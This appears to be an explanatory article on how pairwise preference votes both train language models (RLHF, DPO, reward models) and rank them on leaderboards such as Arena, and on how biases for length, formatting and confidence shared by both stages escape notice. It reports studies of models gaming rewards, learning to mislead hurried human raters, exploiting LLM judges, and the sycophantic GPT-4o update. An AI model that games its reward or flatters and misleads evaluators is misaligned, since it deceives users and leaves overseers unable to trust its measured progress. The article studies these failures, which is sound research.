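# Shared Blind Spots When Pairwise Preferences Both Train and Evaluate Language Models

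## Pairwise comparisons as a training signal and as a leaderboard score

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these comparisons during training to steer a model towards the kinds of answer that judges prefer. After release, further comparisons rank the model against its rivals on leaderboards, most visibly on Arena, a public website where visitors have cast millions of votes. The judges and prompts differ between the two stages, but the judges answer much the same question, and the same statistical model converts their choices into numbers.

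This overlap matters if voters favor traits that have little to do with quality. For example, if they prefer longer or more confident answers, correct or not, training will make answers longer and more confident, and the model's leaderboard score will rise as if it had improved. How much this happens in practice is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what goes into the scores.

### From choices to scores

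Scores out of ten are hard to compare across people, because one person's seven is another person's five. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they built the site around comparisons because a large and changing crowd will not share a grading rubric, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. A drawback of comparisons is that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 20 models make 190 pairs and 200 models make 19,900.

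A pile of choices is not yet a score. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a single number *s* and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The log-odds that A beats B (the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal A's score minus B's. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7, the odds are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so A should win about 62% of the time.

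The Elo rating used in chess is the same idea in a different unit. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. In the example, A leads B by 87 points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 174 points to 73%.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five to every score changes none of them. The scores also give predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. If A scores 0.5 above B and B scores 0.5 above C, the model predicts that A will beat C 73% of the time. Real voters may not fit this assumption, since they could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Chiang and colleagues point out that one can still compute usable error bars for the fitted scores when the assumption fails, provided the formula is suitably robust.

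### Training on comparisons

The modern use of comparisons in training goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the software agent trained to maximise the network's predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues compared their method to chess ratings. A difference in predicted reward estimates the chance that a person picks one clip over the other, just as a difference in Elo points estimates the chance that one player beats another.

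Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model is a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, *r(x, y)*, for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*. For each comparison, with *y_w* the answer that the person chose and *y_l* the one they rejected, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

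The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made. If the reward model gives 1.2 to the chosen answer and 0.7 to the rejected one, the loss is 0.47. With the two scores reversed, it is 0.97. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over tens of thousands of comparisons, and afterwards the model can score answers that no person has read. Reinforcement learning uses these scores because it requires far more judgments than people could supply.

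The next step trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy: a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Training raises the average reward of the policy's answers but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model before this stage, usually already fine-tuned on good example answers. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero if the two models are identical. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of output and keeps its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on,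 since the reward model's scores may be unreliable on other text.

The constant β sets the weight of the penalty and has a large effect. In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and differ by 0.5 in reward. With β at 1, the policy favours the higher-reward answer 62% to 38%, the same split as among the voters. With β at 0.1, the odds are e^5, or about 148 to 1.

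*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The whole procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

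A year later Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy and runs it backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then one can read the reward off the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

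Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one takes the difference. Write ρ(y) for the fraction that remains, which is how many times more probable the answer *y* has become since the start of training. The Bradley-Terry loss then turns into

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

which developers can minimise directly on a fixed set of comparisons, with no reinforcement learning and no new answers to sample along the way. It is a real saving in engineering. The votes and the likelihood are the same as before, though, so whatever the votes favour, DPO has the same reason to favour it. (Developers also train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and there no vote is needed.)

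These groups also judged their results mostly by comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the Reddit poster's own. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model won 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from example summaries. They noted that the new models wrote longer summaries, and that differences in length accounted for about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter model and its counterpart without human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues also used labeler preference as their main metric, and the largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. In one of their other tests, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text.

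### Arena and its scores

Arena moved this kind of evaluation outside the developers' offices. Researchers in a university collaboration called LMSYS launched it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as "A is better", "B is better", "tie", and "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The site picks the two models, and Chiang and colleagues designed its sampling to favour pairs where one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. Visitors can also chat with models they choose by name, but Arena's leaderboards exclude votes from those modes.

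Arena turns votes into scores with a logistic regression that has one coefficient per model, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote becomes a row of numbers with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, and the outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression finds the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable, reweighting the votes to make up for the uneven sampling of pairs. The site shows the result on an Elo-like scale as the Arena score, which it used to call the Elo score. It originally computed actual Elo ratings, which change after every game. Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting all the votes together because the resulting Bradley-Terry coefficients are better statistical estimates.

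Side by side, the two uses look like this:

| | Reward model | Arena leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | Each answer to each prompt | Each language model as a whole |
| Source of the score | A neural network that reads the text | One fitted coefficient |
| Typical voters | Paid labelers | Visitors to the site |
| Loss for each decisive vote | −log σ(winner's score − loser's score) | −log σ(winner's score − loser's score) |
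| Purpose | To guide training | To rank finished models |

The regression can also include other variables, such as the difference in length between the two answers. Arena does this in a correction it calls style control.

Scores come with confidence intervals, and small leads often mean little. Arena now prints a rank spread next to each model's rank, showing the range of places the model could hold given the uncertainty. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. A model listed sixth could be as high as third if only two others are clearly above it.

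Arena took its present name in January 2026, after a period as LMArena, and at the time reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualised revenue at $100 million in June, from a paid service that sells detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other businesses. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). By late 2026 it has separate leaderboards for text, search, coding and agents, and some of its newer measures cover more than which answer people liked, including an index of how often agents misbehave in real sessions. Arena also passes some of its visitors' feedback, including votes, to model developers "to help them build better models", according to its *How It Works*.

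### Language models as judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have another language model make them instead. This LLM judge reads a prompt and two answers together and picks the better answer or declares a tie, whereas a reward model scores each answer alone. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

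Win rates turn a judge's comparisons into a ranking. One well-known benchmark, described in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), uses 500 hard prompts from Arena. The model under test answers each prompt, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. A model that wins 300 of the 500 comparisons has a win rate of 60%, which would put it about 70 Elo points above the baseline. To support the benchmark, its designers argued that its results tracked Arena's human votes better than other automated tests did, so human preference is still the standard, though indirectly.

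LLM judges have biases of their own. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time; for an early Claude model the figure was 24%. A common remedy is to ask twice and count a win only if the same answer wins in both positions. Zheng and colleagues also took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current judges. Zheng and colleagues suggest that judges agree well with people because the judges have often been trained with RLHF themselves, and this explanation is less dated than the percentages. Such training makes judges a less independent check on models trained the same way. Judges also supply preferences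 for training, as *FairJudge* (2026) notes, so a single judge's preferences can influence both a model's training and its evaluation.

### Votes without reasons

Each comparison in these datasets records a prompt, two answers and a choice, but not the reason for the choice. Suppose 62 of 100 voters prefer A because B contains an error, and 62 of 100 voters in a second group prefer A because it has neater headings. The fitted gap is about 85 Elo points in both cases, and a reward model would be trained in the same way to score A higher.

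Researchers have long known about this limit. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning in simulated robotics and control tasks, warns that the standard fit has no information about the type or degree of a rater's systematic bias, which can lead to poor inferences. Christiano and colleagues allowed for one sort of error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. But random errors only pull win rates towards one half, whereas a taste that many voters share pushes them in a consistent direction, and the equations count that shift as quality.

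Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method captured the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. They also checked whether those preferences were peculiar to that group. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose votes they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. Because the scores carry over fairly well to new people, one labeler's eccentricity is less of a worry, but the result does little to rule out a habit that most people share.

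To estimate how much Arena's voters miss, Chiang and colleagues gave Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, 160 past battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The model names were hidden, and the experts were told to check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. The crowd agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of battles and 90% in the other. Chiang and colleagues considered this agreement high enough to validate the votes, and it probably was for ranking models that far apart. They attributed most of the gap between the crowd-expert and expert-expert agreement rates to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Against Llama-2-13b, the weaker of the two opponents, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the time with the crowd and 87% to 89% with the experts.

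## How an error shared by training and evaluation escapes notice

A few lines of algebra are enough to state the problem. Suppose that voters choose according to a utility with two parts:

$$u(y) = q(y) + b\,f(y)$$

Here *q* is the quality of an answer in log-odds, the unit of the Bradley-Terry model, and *f* is a superficial feature such as length, measured in standard deviations across ordinary answers. The constant *b* is how much voters favor an answer for each additional standard deviation of the feature. If *b* is zero, voters respond to quality alone.

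Now put a model after training against the same model before it. With Δ for the average change in its answers,

$$\text{measured gain} = \Delta q + b\,\Delta f$$

and a leaderboard reports only the total. Say that quality falls by 0.2, the feature rises by one standard deviation and *b* is 0.5. The measured gain is then 0.3. The trained model wins 57.4% of votes and climbs about 52 Elo points. Judges indifferent to the feature would prefer it only 45.0% of the time, a loss of about 35 points. (For simplicity, the changes here are the same on every prompt.) Any rise in the feature above 0.4 standard deviations would hide this loss of quality.

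The feature rises because the reward model learns *b* as well as *q* from the votes, and training then steers the policy towards high-scoring answers. The score can also mislead when quality rises. If quality rose by 0.2 instead, the leaderboard would show a gain of 122 points, of which only 35 would come from quality. Language models have clearly improved over the years, so exaggerated gains are probably more common than declines that look like gains.

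### Why held-out votes do not reveal the bias

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out votes, comparisons kept out of its training. This is a good way to check whether the model has merely memorised its data, but the held-out votes come from the same voters and contain the same *b*.

Suppose answer A is better by 0.2 and answer B has one standard deviation more of the feature. With *b* at 0.5, 57.4% of voters choose B. A reward model that has learned the bias also picks B, so it matches 57.4% of the held-out votes. A reward model that measures only quality picks A and matches 42.6%. Its average loss is also higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.68 for the biased model. A developer who picks the model with the higher held-out accuracy will therefore pick the biased one.

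Collecting more votes does not remove the error either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief. It assumes a fully flexible reward model, unlimited votes and voters whom the Bradley-Terry model describes correctly. Under these assumptions, it proves that the fitted reward favours agreeing answers over correcting ones exactly when the voters favour them on average, with the average taken in log-odds. Because the average is in log-odds, voters could prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction, if they reject a few of the agreeing answers overwhelmingly.

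In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer different answers. This is a hypothesis, and they have a plan for testing it but no measurements yet. A lasting shift of this kind would survive averaging even if every rater decided independently. Shared working conditions could also make raters' errors correlated, in which case a large dataset contains less information than its size suggests.

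Evaluating on new prompts does not guard against a shared error if the judge stays the same. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only for measurement. On problems outside the training set, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. A developer without an answer key could not have known when to stop training. In a variant where the judge compared two solutions, its scores diverged from actual correctness faster, because it preferred solutions for reasons besides correctness.

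### Goodhart's law

These are cases of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as worded in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Votes may track quality well among answers that nobody has tuned to win votes, but much less well after such tuning.

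*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems that arise when agents are part of the world they reason about, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players who are somewhat less skilled than hoped. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when extra detail improves a short answer but ruins a long one. In adversarial Goodhart, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines it, someone games the measure.

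Causal Goodhart most closely matches the case of a superficial feature. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for a high reward will then produce longer answers that are no better.

The expected damage depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, the same form as *q* + *bf*. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, only a very weak version of the law holds. If extreme discrepancies are common enough that their distribution has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top-scoring items. Earlier proofs assumed that the discrepancy is independent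 of the goal, which is implausible for language models because long answers are often more thorough. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and found that dependence does not change the kind of effect when extremes are rare in both the goal and the discrepancy. They also constructed an example in which heavy-tailed discrepancies still cause over-optimisation despite the dependence.

Goodhart's law explains why a measure deteriorates, but people may still notice that it has. If a school drills its pupils for one exam, their results on a different exam will show how much they learned. In the worked example, judges with *b* at zero provide that kind of check, and they would report a loss of 35 points. When the evaluation has the same *b* as the training signal, this check is missing. The error is then a shared blind spot, and each increase in the feature counts as progress.

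### Four ways to share an error

Training and evaluation can share an error through the kind of people who judge, the data or prompts, the judging model, or the choice of which version to release. Several of these may affect one system at once.

An error can escape notice when training and evaluation rely on the same kind of rater, even if the individuals differ. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that discussions of training often treat as one: whether an answer is correct, whether a person in a hurry approves of it, and how a reward model that imitates such people scores it. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model fitted to Arena votes. Then they recruited 35 freelancers, gave them three minutes per answer and paid them double for a correct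 verdict. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before and 70.2% after.

The freelancers judged single answers instead of comparing two and had a financial reason to be careful, so the weakness they shared with Arena's voters is probably general. The model was small and is now old, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems.

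Shared data can have a similar effect even when no people do the evaluating. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that preference models may take their biases from quirks in the training data. If one such model supplies the reward and another trained on the same votes evaluates the result, the two can agree because they share a bias. A familiar writing style may be one such quirk. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models give higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's output. The model families it implicates (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) appear often in Arena's data and other public preference datasets. This suggests, but does not prove, that reward models learn from such data to favour a recognisable style.

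On sites like Arena, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like answers full of technical detail. A reward model that has no information about who is voting may overvalue jargon in general. If the evaluation draws its prompts and votes from the same mix of users, this error will look like skill. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias toward sycophancy is stronger when the prompt's author is the judge, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it.

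The most direct way for training and evaluation to share an error is to use the same model as the judge in both. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small Qwen models solve grade-school mathematics problems and judge their own solutions without an answer key, then trained them to prefer the solutions they had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were actually correct went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the gap between the judge's verdicts and actual correctness did not widen.

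Judges from other developers also missed many of the wrong answers, and they missed more after the training. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel of three model families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so wrong answers that look right to one tend to look right to the others. In support of this, a judge that had accepted 72% of wrong answers accepted only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review.

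Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by limiting the models' written reasoning. The judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so it can be inflated less on tasks that a model mostly gets right. With full reasoning and a starting accuracy of 76% to 88%, the gap was 9 to 13 percentage points.

An error can also enter when developers choose among finished candidates. Suppose one candidate improves quality by 0.1 and leaves the feature unchanged, while another is the trained model from the worked example, which has lower quality and a higher feature value. Based on the votes, the first is 17 Elo points ahead of the current model and the second is 52 points ahead, so the developers ship the worse model. This can happen even if the training signal was unbiased and the candidates differ by chance.

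Something like this happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. Before the launch, it tried the new model on a small share of users and got good results on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI later wrote that the testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". The extra reward was only one of several changes in the update, and OpenAI described its account of the causes as an early assessment. But user ratings helped both to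 train the model and to approve it, and the warning came from testers who were not relying on those ratings.

### When evaluators have different tastes

In practice the two biases will seldom be equal. The bias in the reward influences how far the feature moves during training, and the evaluators' own *b* determines how that movement affects the score. For the model in the worked example, the results would be:

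| Evaluators' *b* | Measured gain (log-odds) | Win rate | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.3 | 57.4% | +52 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | 52.5% | +17 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 45.0% | −35 |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | 37.8% | −87 |

Evaluators who share only part of the bias still report progress, but less of it. If a model improves greatly by its training reward but only a little by an outside evaluation, developers have reason to suspect a bias. However, the gap reflects only the part of the bias that the evaluators do not share, and agreement between the two scores does not show how much bias they have in common.

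*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model judged the answers during training. It soon gave them much higher rewards, but scores from a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed only limited improvement, which exposed the problem. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, learned to exploit the weaknesses of LLM judges. It scored well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that also uses an LLM judge, so the score did not reveal the problem.

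The error is easiest to detect in the last row of the table, where evaluators dislike what the reward model favours. Wen and colleagues cite an early summarisation model that was rewarded for word overlap with reference summaries. It learned to score highly with barely readable text, which anyone who looked at the summaries could reject. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* similarly describes reward models that favour more verbosity than people want, so human evaluation might expose the error. But evaluators with an aversion also distort the result. In the table, the loss they report is more than double the true loss, and they would mark the model down by 17 points even if its quality had risen by 0.2.

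### When a feature counts as superficial

So far the example has assumed that *f* is not part of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious, for a given set of answers, if knowing its value gives no further information about an answer's true quality once you know the prompt and the answer's other features. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which other features are included. It may be spurious if thoroughness is among them, but otherwise length serves as a proxy for thoroughness and counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition will class such partly informative features as relevant.

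The right length also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a good summary should be more concise than good creative writing, and that either can be too long or too short. One fixed value of *b* for length would then be wrong for both.

Comparisons can partly show what voters respond to. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, under suitable assumptions, comparisons identify the difference in reward between two answers to a prompt. One assumption is that every combination of features can occur in the data. If formal answers are always the long ones, no number of votes will separate formality from length. If the two only tend to go together, separating them takes a lot of data. Asking people for their reasons can help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which deals with agents' behaviour instead of text, adds a stated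 reason to each comparison. Its reward models were much less likely to rely on features that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour.

Knowing exactly what voters respond to still does not settle which responses are errors. For any number *c*,

$$q + b f = (q + c f) + (b - c) f$$

so one can move any amount of the feature from the bias into the quality without changing a single predicted vote. With *c* at 0.5 in the worked example, quality rose by 0.3 and voters have no bias at all. With *c* at zero, quality fell by 0.2 and they have a bias of 0.5. Both accounts predict a win rate of 57.4%.

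Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of what the person wants and how well the person pursues it. Any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, given suitable assumptions about the person's mistakes. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because someone who wants something and chooses well is about as simple to describe as someone who wants the opposite and always chooses badly. Inferring what a person wants therefore requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and we cannot get those from the behaviour alone.

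People share many such assumptions, so the difficulty is often only theoretical. Hardly anyone, for example, would defend padding an answer with a reworded copy of itself. Professional work offers harder cases. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess legal documents that a Claude model had written at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 tasks. The lawyers chose the version of higher intended quality in 66.9% of direct comparisons. When they scored versions separately against detailed criteria written by legal experts, that version came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half.

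The better versions were usually also longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker version in 300 pairs to reverse which document was longer, then asked lawyers to choose again. Assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The researchers decline to call this a bias because, they note, quality in law often lies in edge cases, nuance and attention to detail, which may take more words. They also had no neutral standard for judging quality, since in their view each method of assessment "is itself a definition of quality".

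## What human voters reward besides correctness

Researchers cannot tell from votes alone which of the voters' habits are mistakes, so they add information of their own. Some plant errors in answers, so that they know which answer is worse before anyone votes. Others rewrite answers to change a single feature, such as how confident they sound. Researchers can also look for features that predict existing votes. This is cheaper and can cover tens of thousands of votes, but a feature may predict votes without having caused them.

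Much of the best-known work dates from 2023 and early 2024 and used answers from models that are now obsolete. Its findings about people have probably aged better than its findings about models.

### Length

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 different ways. The answers ran to about 100 or about 50 words. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some imitated a language learner's spelling or grammar. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. On Amazon's crowdsourcing site, 377 workers judged every pair in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all, and 20 experts with master's degrees judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji then computed an Elo rating for each kind of answer, as if it were a model:

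| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

In the crowd's votes, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding about three major errors lowered it by only 66. In the experts' votes, the drops were 133 and 270 points. The two groups penalized short answers about equally and differed mainly in how heavily they penalized errors. These ratings imply that the crowd would choose the long, badly wrong answer over the short, correct one about 58% of the time, and the experts about 31%. The experts' figures are rough, because a given kind of answer could appear in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

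Some of the preference for length may reflect a reasonable taste for detail, but the crowd also seems to have missed the errors. When Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, short answers with major errors scored 955 for accuracy, only slightly below the 963 for short correct answers.

Later raters did better on a similar task. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers put one to three wrong numbers, names or dates into one of two long factual answers. Three annotators chose the more accurate answer about 63% of the time, chose the less accurate one about 19% of the time, and declared a tie 18% of the time.

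Votes on naturally occurring answers also favour length, by varying amounts. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyses votes on answers to research questions and reports that a difference in length was associated with a 21.4-point change in win rate. *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about the scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.14 in its Bradley-Terry regression, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 on Arena and its sister sites for images and search. SciArena's voters may be better at judging substance, or they may ask questions for which length matters less.

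### Formatting

The evidence on formatting comes mostly from regressions. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derived the features to study from the data. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input using only a few features, then reduced the difference to about four active features out of 32. A language model described the features in words, and a logistic regression estimated how much the win rate changed with each feature, holding the difference in word count fixed.

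They applied this method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. On Arena, using headings, lists and bold type was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. Arena's two answers usually come from different models, so neat formatting might partly be a sign of a stronger model. That explanation does not apply to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, because a single model wrote all its candidate answers. There, using paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a win rate 48 points lower. Direct, on-topic answers had a win rate 36 points higher, so these annotators also rewarded substance.

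The formatting effect is large and appears in several datasets, but Movva and colleagues did not reformat any answers to see whether votes would change. They caution that the features they identified may not cause people's preferences. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. This was probably because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to avoid the topic where it is relevant.

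Citations are another visible feature, but findings about them conflict. SciArena reports that voters on *Search Arena* (2025) liked answers with more citations, whether or not the citations were properly attributed to specific claims. SciArena's own voters clearly preferred correct attribution. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found that people preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. Voters can spot these mismatches without opening any sources.

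### Confidence

A confident tone could please voters directly, or it could stop them from noticing errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found good evidence that it hides errors. They instructed models to answer in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain tone, and collected ratings of 1,500 answers. Some crowd workers scored overall quality, others marked errors, and others rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

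The crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may just seem more assertive to people.

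Whether voters actively prefer confidence is less clear. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty and doubt. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of rejected answers and 4.5% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, plain statements did slightly better than emphatic ones, and hedged statements did worse than both.

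A separate experiment suggests that emphasis adds so little because people already hear a plain statement as confident. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an assistant's answers about obscure capital cities or look them up. The participants saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's". They relied on both plain and emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time, and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

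The newer analysis by Movva and colleagues found that how voters react to doubt depends on the setting. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI developer Anthropic in which crowd workers chose the more helpful reply, expressing uncertainty or deflecting was associated with a 14-point lower win rate. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points. But in PRISM, where annotators often discussed contested subjects such as abortion, asserting a definite opinion was associated with an 8-point lower win rate.

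A small analysis from November 2026, *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (micjm, 2026), found no sign that models that sound more confident rank higher with voters. It used an automated rater to compare the final messages of coding agents in about 3,000 battles between 12 models. Condescension did correlate with rank, at 0.57 with a p-value of 0.052, although the rater saw no difference in condescension in 95% of pairs when it had that option. Twelve models are too few to settle either question. Even if the measured correlation between confidence and rank were exactly zero, the true one could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.57. The analysis also does not control for the models' ability, so the confidence result gives some reason to doubt a strong effect, but little more.

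### Agreement with the user

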